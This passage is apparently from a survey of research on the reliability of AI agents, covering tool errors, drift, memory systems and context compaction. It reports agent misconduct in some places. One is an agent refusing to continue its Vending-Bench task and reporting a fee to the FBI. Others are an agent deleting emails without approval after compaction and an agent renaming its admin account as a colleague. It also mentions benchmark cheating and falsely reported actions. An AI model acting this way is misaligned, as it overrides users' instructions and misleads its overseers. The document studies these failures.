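GPT-5.4 did best, with an average success rate of 65.36%. It solved 91.12% of the tasks at least once but only 25.25% (128 tasks) on all 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both averaged about 38%, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once (84.22%, compared with 70.02% for Opus), while Opus solved more on all 20 runs (13.81%, compared with 3.16% for Kimi).

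Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In most failed runs, the tools had therefore returned some sign of trouble. In another 12.1%, a call worked but changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value. In 2.5%, the agent never attempted the necessary change, and in the remaining 7.9% the fault was in its reply. These shares are averages over all 12 models, including two that succeeded on about 5% of runs, so the strongest models may fail differently.

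Agents often encounter tool errors. Dong and colleagues logged 177,700 tool results on nine public tests and found that 14% were errors. If errors were independent, an agent that made ten calls would get at least one error about 77% of the time. They also cite a test in which unreliable tool output cut GPT-5.2's success on τ²-bench tasks from 81% to 61%, a much larger loss than in the Princeton fault test.

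### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for the harness to block, as the model writes a call, every token that would break the tool's definition. The model then cannot name a tool that is missing or enter a month above 12. In one CAR-bench run, GPT-5 entered 2025 as the month, which a definition allowing only 1 to 12 would have prevented. But this does not prevent the other errors in the first table, and it can encourage invented arguments. If the definition requires a number of bags and the traveller has not given one, the model has to make up a number to complete the call. It needs an alternative, such as a value for "unknown" or the freedom to ask a question instead.

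A warning in the prompt is easy to add but had little effect in *The Reasoning Trap*, where it lowered the hallucination rate with no tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. The researchers also trained the model for honesty with pairs of replies, one to imitate and one to avoid. In the replies to imitate, the model admitted when a tool was missing but used the tool when it was available, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. This training cut the rate to 55.8%, but the score on tool tasks fell by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34.

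Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are impossible. If q is the share of requests that no tool fits, then

share handled correctly = (1 − q) × correct calls + q × correct refusals

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, the version of the proof model with the least agent training got 93.5% of simple Python calls right and declined 21.7% of the requests it should have declined. The version with the most got 83.8% and 67.1%. The second version handles more requests correctly only if more than about 18% of all requests should be declined. But that calculation treats all mistakes as equal. An airline might prefer the second version even if that share were much lower, because a wrong cancellation does more harm than a wrong refusal.

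Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of usefulness can be avoided, although Yin and colleagues call it unavoidable. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tasks with realistic tool errors and corrections from users. The model's score for declining to call a tool rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, and its multi-turn score rose from 35.4% to 47.1%. The only score that fell on the Berkeley test was for expert-written one-turn calls, which dropped by 1.4 points.

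OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for addressing false reports, which trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. This could let the traveller know that the refund is still outstanding, but it does not stop the agent from skipping the refund call.

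## Experiments on drift over long runs

Zhao's arithmetic chains showed that a model can fail more often on the same steps when the task is longer. Researchers call this drift, a word they use for at least four problems. The error rate per step can rise, as when an airline's agent reads the first ten bookings correctly and then starts to misread later ones. The agent can lose its goal, for example by looking for the most comfortable Friday flight when the traveller wanted the cheapest. A standing instruction can weaken, as when the agent stops asking for confirmation before it charges a card, although the rule is still in its prompt. If compaction has removed the rule, that is a different fault. The agent can also get stuck in a loop and repeat the same search until the harness stops it.

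### Execution without planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the first problem by removing most other sources of error. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The list supplies the knowledge and the user's words supply the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

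The researchers had seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Some of that decline would occur even at a constant error rate, because errors accumulate. To find out whether the error rate itself rose, the researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell as the run went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

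During such a run, the input gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so length could not explain a difference in accuracy between histories with few mistakes and those with many. A loss of accuracy after an entirely correct history had to come from length.

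Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the first turn even when all earlier answers were correct. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect called self-conditioning.

The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect even at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at it.

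### What reasoning changed

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right answer, not just to continue the text. Another is that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

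Gemma3 models told to reason step by step still did worse after mistakes. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The same instruction made little difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

Deleting all but the most recent turns helped because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But an airline's agent that kept only the last few messages might lose the record of which booking the traveller wanted to change.

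Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up a list of up to 2,176 words correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six.

It is less clear how common self-conditioning is in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the misunderstanding that caused it persists.

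### From five minutes to two hours

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used more realistic tasks. They wrote 396 in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long each would take a person. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table gives averages over the ten models in the simpler harness. The last three rows show the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance.

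| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| Software subtasks | 90% | 59% | 57% | 44% |
| Web research subtasks | 80% | 72% | 59% | 63% |
| Document subtasks | 74% | 69% | 66% | 71% |

Longer tasks were harder in software but barely harder in document processing. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

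Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If each 30–120 minute task were like four short ones in a row, the model should have completed 33% of the longer tasks (0.758⁴), but it completed only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. The factor of four is also arbitrary. These results therefore neither show nor rule out that the error rate rises during a run.

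The researchers also report that on longer tasks, agents more often failed before finishing the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They attribute this to agents persisting in early errors, but it could also mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

The variance ratio is the variance in success rates across the longer tasks divided by the variance across the shorter ones. It was 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and at most 1.3 for the others. These ratios largely reflect the average success rates, since a pass-or-fail result with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). MiniMax M2.5 completed 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones, and these two figures alone give a ratio of 2.4, close to the measured 2.6. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether repeated runs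 of the same task became less consistent.

The measure of sudden collapse, which the researchers call meltdown, has a similar problem. It uses entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its calls over many tools. A run counts as a meltdown if the entropy of about five consecutive calls rises above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of runs for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, but in 4% or fewer for the rest. Khanal and colleagues think strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes go wrong. But switching between tools can also be a sign of good work. The measure also misses the loops people usually mean by "meltdown", because an agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of zero.

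### A simulated business

Loops and collapses were easy to see in an earlier test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It emails suppliers, sets prices and sends an assistant agent to restock the machine. Each job is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of the history, but it can save notes.

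Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

The trouble usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived. When the assistant could not find them, the agent only needed to wait. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to carry on. In another run, o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them for about 1,300 messages. Recovery was rare, though a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent resumed sales after it noticed the date on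 an old email.

A full context window does not explain these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its window filled, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own did. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one. This result fits self-conditioning, since a longer window can hold more of the agent's own mistaken conclusions, but Backlund and Petersson did not test that explanation.

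These results come from models from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that a second version of the test covers a simulated year, and that in another, several agents compete. It also points out that little can be learned from a final balance about why an agent failed.

### Keeping to a goal

An agent may carry out every step correctly but for the wrong purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets the agent's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions, and each available share serves only one of these goals. The agent then receives news stories and emails that press it to pursue the other goal but never order it to change. The drift score is 0 if the agent invests as it would without this pressure, and its maximum is 1.

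When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had drift scores above 0.9. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt added that profit was the model's "one and only goal". The high scores may therefore partly reflect an ambiguous instruction, since a fund manager told to maximize profit might reasonably still listen to investors who care about emissions.

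In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across models, agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so length alone was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The more of these replies the history contained, the more the agent drifted, as if it were copying them. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. But it is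 consistent with the supplied-plan experiment, which also held length constant and changed the content.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and a clearer prompt. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 steps and drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

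This could affect a company that starts conversations with a cheap model and passes the difficult ones to a better model. But inherited drift depended on the task. In a simulated hospital queue, where the agent only had to put patients in order, nearly all the newer models recovered from the same kind of handover. The researchers suspect the simpler choices made recovery easier.

A model's own history can also mislead it. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new one.

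### Standing instructions and reminders

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed ways to measure and control drift from system instructions in dialogue. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that this drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower, rather than growing for as long as the conversation lasts, as many people had assumed.

In one of their experiments, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It always had to use three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user pushed for a more casual style. Drift at turn t, written D(t), was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, a measure of how much the two differ. The researchers then fitted the change from each turn to the next:

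D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below it. Dongre and colleagues found a negative b for every model and interpret it as a force that pulls the model back towards a stable level.

A simpler explanation is that D varied at random around a fixed average, with no link between one turn and the next. In that case b would be about −1, because a lower value would normally follow an unusually high one. The fitted values for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. The data therefore show no build-up of drift over eight turns, but also no sign of a force that corrects it. The measure could also miss drift that both models share, because GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation.

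The evidence on reminders comes mainly from τ-bench, where small open models played the customer. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced divergence by 6 to 12% and raised another model's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The paper also gives a second set of figures, with reductions of 16 to 42%. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders. Reminders probably help, but how much is uncertain. Restating the user's requests also helped in the experiments by Laban and colleagues.

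Long runs can fail even if drift is bounded. An agent that breaks a rule at a low but constant rate has not drifted, but it will probably break the rule at some point in a long run.

An agent may ignore a standing instruction for reasons other than drift. Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt and immediately contradicted it in a user message. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. There was no long history to weaken the instruction, so the latter two apparently gave priority to the newer message.

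### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested how long agents stick to a decision. They adapted a well-known experiment with children. The agent could eat one marshmallow at any time or wait 20 steps and get two. In 84,540 runs with eight models, about 82% of agents waited until the end. About 6% ate at the first step, before there was any history to cause drift.

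The hazard rate, here the chance of eating at each step, followed different patterns in different models, which a single curve for all agents would hide. It was low and almost flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and rose again late in the run for Llama-3.1-8B. Playing a child rather than an adult multiplied the agent's odds of eating at any given step by 8.65. The rules allow the agent to eat, and impatience fits the role of a child, so this result may reflect good role-play rather than inconsistency.

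GPT-4o mini was among the most reliable models in this test but drifted the most in the trading simulation, possibly because it tends to copy its own past behaviour. An agent only has to repeat its previous action to get the second marshmallow, but it has to do something different to return to an earlier investment goal.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds of eating by 10%, whereas reasoning eliminated self-conditioning in Qwen3. The Qwen3 models had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. In the same study, merely prompting Gemma3 to reason did not work either.

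Scoring, unlike training, might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted, even with reasoning, after it took over the fund. In the running-total test, a model gets full marks for a turn if it adds the next number correctly, even if the total was already wrong. In the trading test, the old shares count against the agent until it sells them. Most customer service is closer to the trading test, since an agent that has booked the wrong flight must correct the booking as well as get the remaining steps right.

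## Tests of memory across turns and sessions

To correct a wrong booking, an agent needs an accurate record of what the traveller asked for and what it has already done. It can keep that record in the model's input, in the running summary that compaction produces, or in an external store that it searches.

### One changed preference

Suppose the traveller who wanted a window seat writes a week later: "Aisle seats from now on, please. I've hurt my knee." A month later the traveller asks for a flight to Madrid and doesn't mention seats.

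If the harness keeps the whole conversation in the model's input, the agent doesn't have to store or look up anything separately. When a user asks for a window seat and later for an aisle seat, the model only has to identify which request came later, though it may miss both in a long history.

A running summary replaces the original messages, so any detail the model leaves out is lost. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that Codex uses, which is to write a handoff note for another model covering progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps and any critical data. If a user switches from a window seat to an aisle seat, the model might omit the new preference or copy the outdated "window seat" from an earlier summary.

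An external store holds short entries such as "prefers aisle seats". A language model usually extracts them from the conversation, and the harness later searches the store and adds the best matches to the agent's input. Each of these extra steps can introduce errors.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The extractor skips the message about the knee | The change is lost |
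| Writing | The agent guesses that the traveller likes front rows, and the extractor stores the guess | The preference is invented |
| Updating | The extractor adds "aisle" but leaves "window" in place | The store contradicts itself |
| Retrieval | A search for flights to Madrid returns only the old entry | The agent has a stale fact |
| Use | The agent receives "aisle" but books whatever seat comes first | The correct fact has no effect |

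### Tests that ask questions

Early memory tests asked questions about long conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, has nearly 2,000 questions about ten conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with a history of about 100,000 tokens. Some of its questions involve facts that change, and others have no answer in the history.

LongMemEval and LoCoMo are no longer much use for ranking the best systems. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that its own system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo. But *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers. With a strict grader, an agent that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 93.6%, so a better system could not be expected to score higher than Agent Zero Memory. The model that graded the answers was also far from strict, accepting up to 63% of deliberately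 wrong ones. Penfield is developing its own memory project, but the answer key is public and anyone can check it.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a harder test called MemoryAgentBench. The agent receives a history of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens in chunks, with an instruction to memorize each one. It then has to find facts, learn a task from examples, understand whole novels and replace outdated facts. In the last task, every statement has a number, and the agent is told that higher numbers are newer.

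GPT-5-mini, given as much of the history as fit in its input, had the best overall score in the main comparison, 60.6. It answered 78% of questions about a single updated fact but only 28% of those that combined several, and no other agent in that comparison did better on the combined questions. They can be answered, since OpenAI's o4-mini got 80% of them right with a history of 6,000 tokens, though only 14% with 32,000.

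These low scores may exaggerate the problem, because the "updated" facts are false. In one example from *CMI-Mem* (2026), the model was asked which language Theodor Herzl speaks. The planted answer was French, but the model answered German from its general knowledge. An update such as a traveller's new seat preference does not conflict with anything the model learned in training.

### Acting on a fact unasked

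*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests whether an agent acts on a preference the user mentioned earlier when the new request does not refer to it. This is harder than answering a question such as "Which seat does the traveller prefer?", which signals that there is a preference to look for. In one task, a chief executive mentions in January that they still go to Blue Bottle when they are out early. Much later they write, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle.

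The test has 600 such tasks for three invented office workers, each with about 500,000 tokens of past messages. The researchers ran each candidate task four times with GPT-5.6-Luna and kept it only if the model succeeded both times with the relevant messages in its input and failed both times without them. The table gives success rates for agents with different memory products.

| Agent | Built-in memory | Mem0 | Honcho | Hindsight | Supermemory |
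|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna in Hermes | 65.7% | 70.7% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| MiniMax M3 in Hermes | 26.5% | 47.8% | 47.3% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 26.3% | 32.3% | 35.8% | – | – |

Even the best agent failed on 29% of the tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could do when given the right messages. That model leads the others partly because the selection removed tasks it could not do. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, whose product leads in two of the three rows. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the product's lead over Hindsight is small enough to be chance.

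Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, looked more closely at facts that change. In their tasks, a user agrees on a refund amount in one session, revises it in another and asks for the refund in a third. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. The table gives the range of success rates on updated facts for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in customer support, IT and personal assistance.

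| Kind of memory | Success on updated facts |
|---|---|
| Full history in the input | 100% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
| Store of facts that overwrites old values | 70–100% |
| Search for past passages with similar meaning | 30–95% |

Search did worst because it returned the old and new amounts together without showing which was newer. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1-mini, the search found the latest value in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A human check suggested the automatic count missed some cases, so the true share is probably a little higher. The full history did well partly because it was short, at no more than six sessions.

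An agent can remember a fact and still fail to act on it. In a small extra test with the full history, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated refunds. In the others, it quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages. An airline might want that caution for refunds but not for seats. An agent can also apply a preference too widely. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a remembered preference is valid but belongs to another person or setting, for example if the traveller were booking for a colleague.

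### Instructions that compaction removes

Compaction can remove a restriction on a task while keeping the task itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The experiment followed a reported case of an agent deleting a user's emails. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

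The researchers then placed 15 such instructions in long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, 17% survived compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Instructions survived more often when they came near the end of the history, the user called them important, or the history was short.

Each artificial chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first one as out of date. That cannot explain the whole loss, because most instructions also disappeared from the research histories, which were not joined. In real programming tasks with instructions from the original fault reports, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions.

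*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks lasting hours. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the harness compacted their histories more often. But the summaries left out some instructions. One test, in which the agent rebuilds an existing program, has three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the models were told to include constraints. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not start it.

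In 44 real programming sessions, 81% of users' constraints were still there after the next compaction. This is much higher than the figures from Wang and colleagues, probably in part because many of the constraints described the product. Summaries lost only 6% of these product constraints, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but a rule about its conduct may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, an airline's agent can look up the Friday booking again, but not the traveller's request to approve every charge.

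Storing instructions separately works better than asking for a more careful summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of standing instructions, which the harness added after each summary. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a crude method that used pattern matching to put constraints back after compression. At the most severe compression, this raised the share of constraints that survived from 2% to 60%.

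### Old evidence before and after compaction

In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. They showed each agent six charts and screenshots, then added unrelated conversation. At four points they asked the same 200 questions, half of which had no answer in the material. They put each question to a fresh copy of the agent so that earlier questions could not affect later answers. The agent had to state whether the question was answerable, name the source and give the answer. The table shows how often agents got both the source and the answer right on the answerable questions.

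| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 83.7% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.0% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 29.0% |

Compaction barely changed GPT-5's score, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's further and partly restored Qwen3-VL-8B's. The summary may have restated evidence that this smaller model could no longer find in a long input. The test used only six pieces of evidence and one harness, so the exact figures may not apply to other agents, but the results show that the models did not all respond in the same way.

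The agent sometimes answered correctly without finding the evidence. At 80,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 47% of the answerable questions correctly, but it gave both the right answer and the right source for only 18%. Requiring it to search its stored files first raised that share by 21 points. After compaction, the same requirement lowered its score by 26 points. In one example with Qwen3-VL-30B, the search ran but returned nothing. Requiring a search also made that model much more likely to answer questions that had no answer.

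### Errors that enter the store

A wrong final answer does not show whether the agent stored a fact badly, failed to update it or misused it, so Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) inspected the memory store after each session in *HaluMem*. They wrote conversations for 20 invented users, with nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should record. The table shows the results for histories of about 160,000 tokens.

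| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 67% |
| Zep | – | 47% | 55% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 35% |

Almost all the failed updates were omissions. The researchers trace them mainly to the writing stage, since a system that never stored "window seat" has no entry to change to "aisle seat".

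The conversations also contained false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS, which stored the most true facts, also stored the most false details, at 55%, compared with 19% for Memobase. When the researchers added irrelevant conversation to bring each history to a million tokens, MemOS stored 71% of the false details, while Mem0 stored only 3% of the true facts. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS. The products may have changed since the tests.

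Some agents also store records of their past work and use them as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), by Xiong and colleagues, found that agents tend to follow these records, including flawed ones. In one experiment, AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's movements, did worse when it stored its own runs than when the researchers replaced them with correct ones. When they added errors to its initial memory, performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even though the agent stored nothing new. This resembles self-conditioning, except that a stored error can return in a different conversation.

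*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing an error from reproducing it in a new memory. Suppose an airline's agent stores the false lesson that basic economy tickets can be changed. If the agent follows that lesson in another run, it reuses the error. If it then repeats the error in a new lesson based on that run, deleting the original entry no longer removes the error.

### Is a memory system better than the full history?

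In independent comparisons, models have often answered better when given the full history. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini with either the full history or 20 facts retrieved by Mem0. The model scored 92.9% with the full history and 57.7% with the retrieved facts on LoCoMo, and 82.4% and 49.0% on LongMemEval. The gap was only seven points on PersonaMem v2, which tests stable personal details. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 42.2 overall on MemoryAgentBench with the history in its input, 41.5 with a simple keyword search and 21.1 with Mem0.

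Developers of memory systems, however, report that these systems produce better answers than giving the model the full history. *MemMachine* (2026) states that this holds on LoCoMo even when the conversation fits in the model's input, because models overlook material in the middle of long texts. *E-mem* (2026) reports better answers than with the full history at one forty-third of the cost.

These results depend heavily on the setup. Mem0 scored 57.7% on LoCoMo in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, but *Agent Zero Memory* lists it at 92.5%. The baseline also varies by model. With the full LongMemEval history, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.2% and GPT-5-mini scored 82.4%, so a developer can make a memory system look good by comparing it with a weak model. In a LongMemEval comparison in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% with the full history,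 65.6% with the paper's own memory system and 59.4% with Mem0.

The case for memory systems is stronger on cost. For N questions about the same history, the two costs are

full history = first question + (N − 1) × discounted repeat

memory system = writing the store + N × reading from it

Sending the full history again costs less because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, writing the memory store cost 4.35 cents per conversation, and each answer from it cost about 0.13 cents. The first question with the full history cost about 2.9 cents. At 100,000 tokens, the memory system became cheaper after about ten questions. These savings are much smaller than the cost of one wrong refund.

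An agent needs memory once its history no longer fits in the model's input, but a more expensive memory system may not be better. On DolphinBench with GPT-5.6-Luna, Supermemory cost $346 in total and scored lower than the built-in memory, which cost $61. In Mishra and Mishra's first test, a fact store combined with search did worse on updated facts than the fact store alone, because the search brought back outdated values. If a traveller's seat preference changes, a single entry that the agent overwrites is therefore safer than a searchable archive of everything the traveller has said.

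## Reading failed runs to find where errors began

A score shows that an agent failed but not where it went wrong. To find out, researchers read the whole trajectory, mark the step where the error began, and trace the error through later steps until the failure becomes visible. The work is slow, but it can uncover failures nobody thought to test for.

### The agent that renamed its own account

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a failed run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner. It then sent its question, addressed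 to Alex, to a different colleague and reported 81 times that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The trouble in this run began when the agent decided to rename the account. It then came to believe that Turner had received the question, so waiting made sense. Two results it received contained evidence of the mistake, but it never reacted to them. Someone who read only the end of the run would conclude that the agent had got stuck.

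Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside its own records. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone either.

### How annotators label a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures in systems where several agents work together. For each failure, three experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step, which the researchers define as

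decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

The experts spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first labels. Often, several agents had made mistakes in the same run, so the experts had to judge which mistake had caused the failure. If an agent had not found a fact online, they visited the website to check whether the fact was there. They settled disagreements by discussion. The labels are still judgements, because the experts did not test them by correcting the steps and running the agents again.

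Other studies measure how well two annotators agree when they work separately. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs, including successful ones. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. Careful readers therefore usually agree on where a run went wrong, though they could still be wrong about the cause.

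### Early errors and late symptoms

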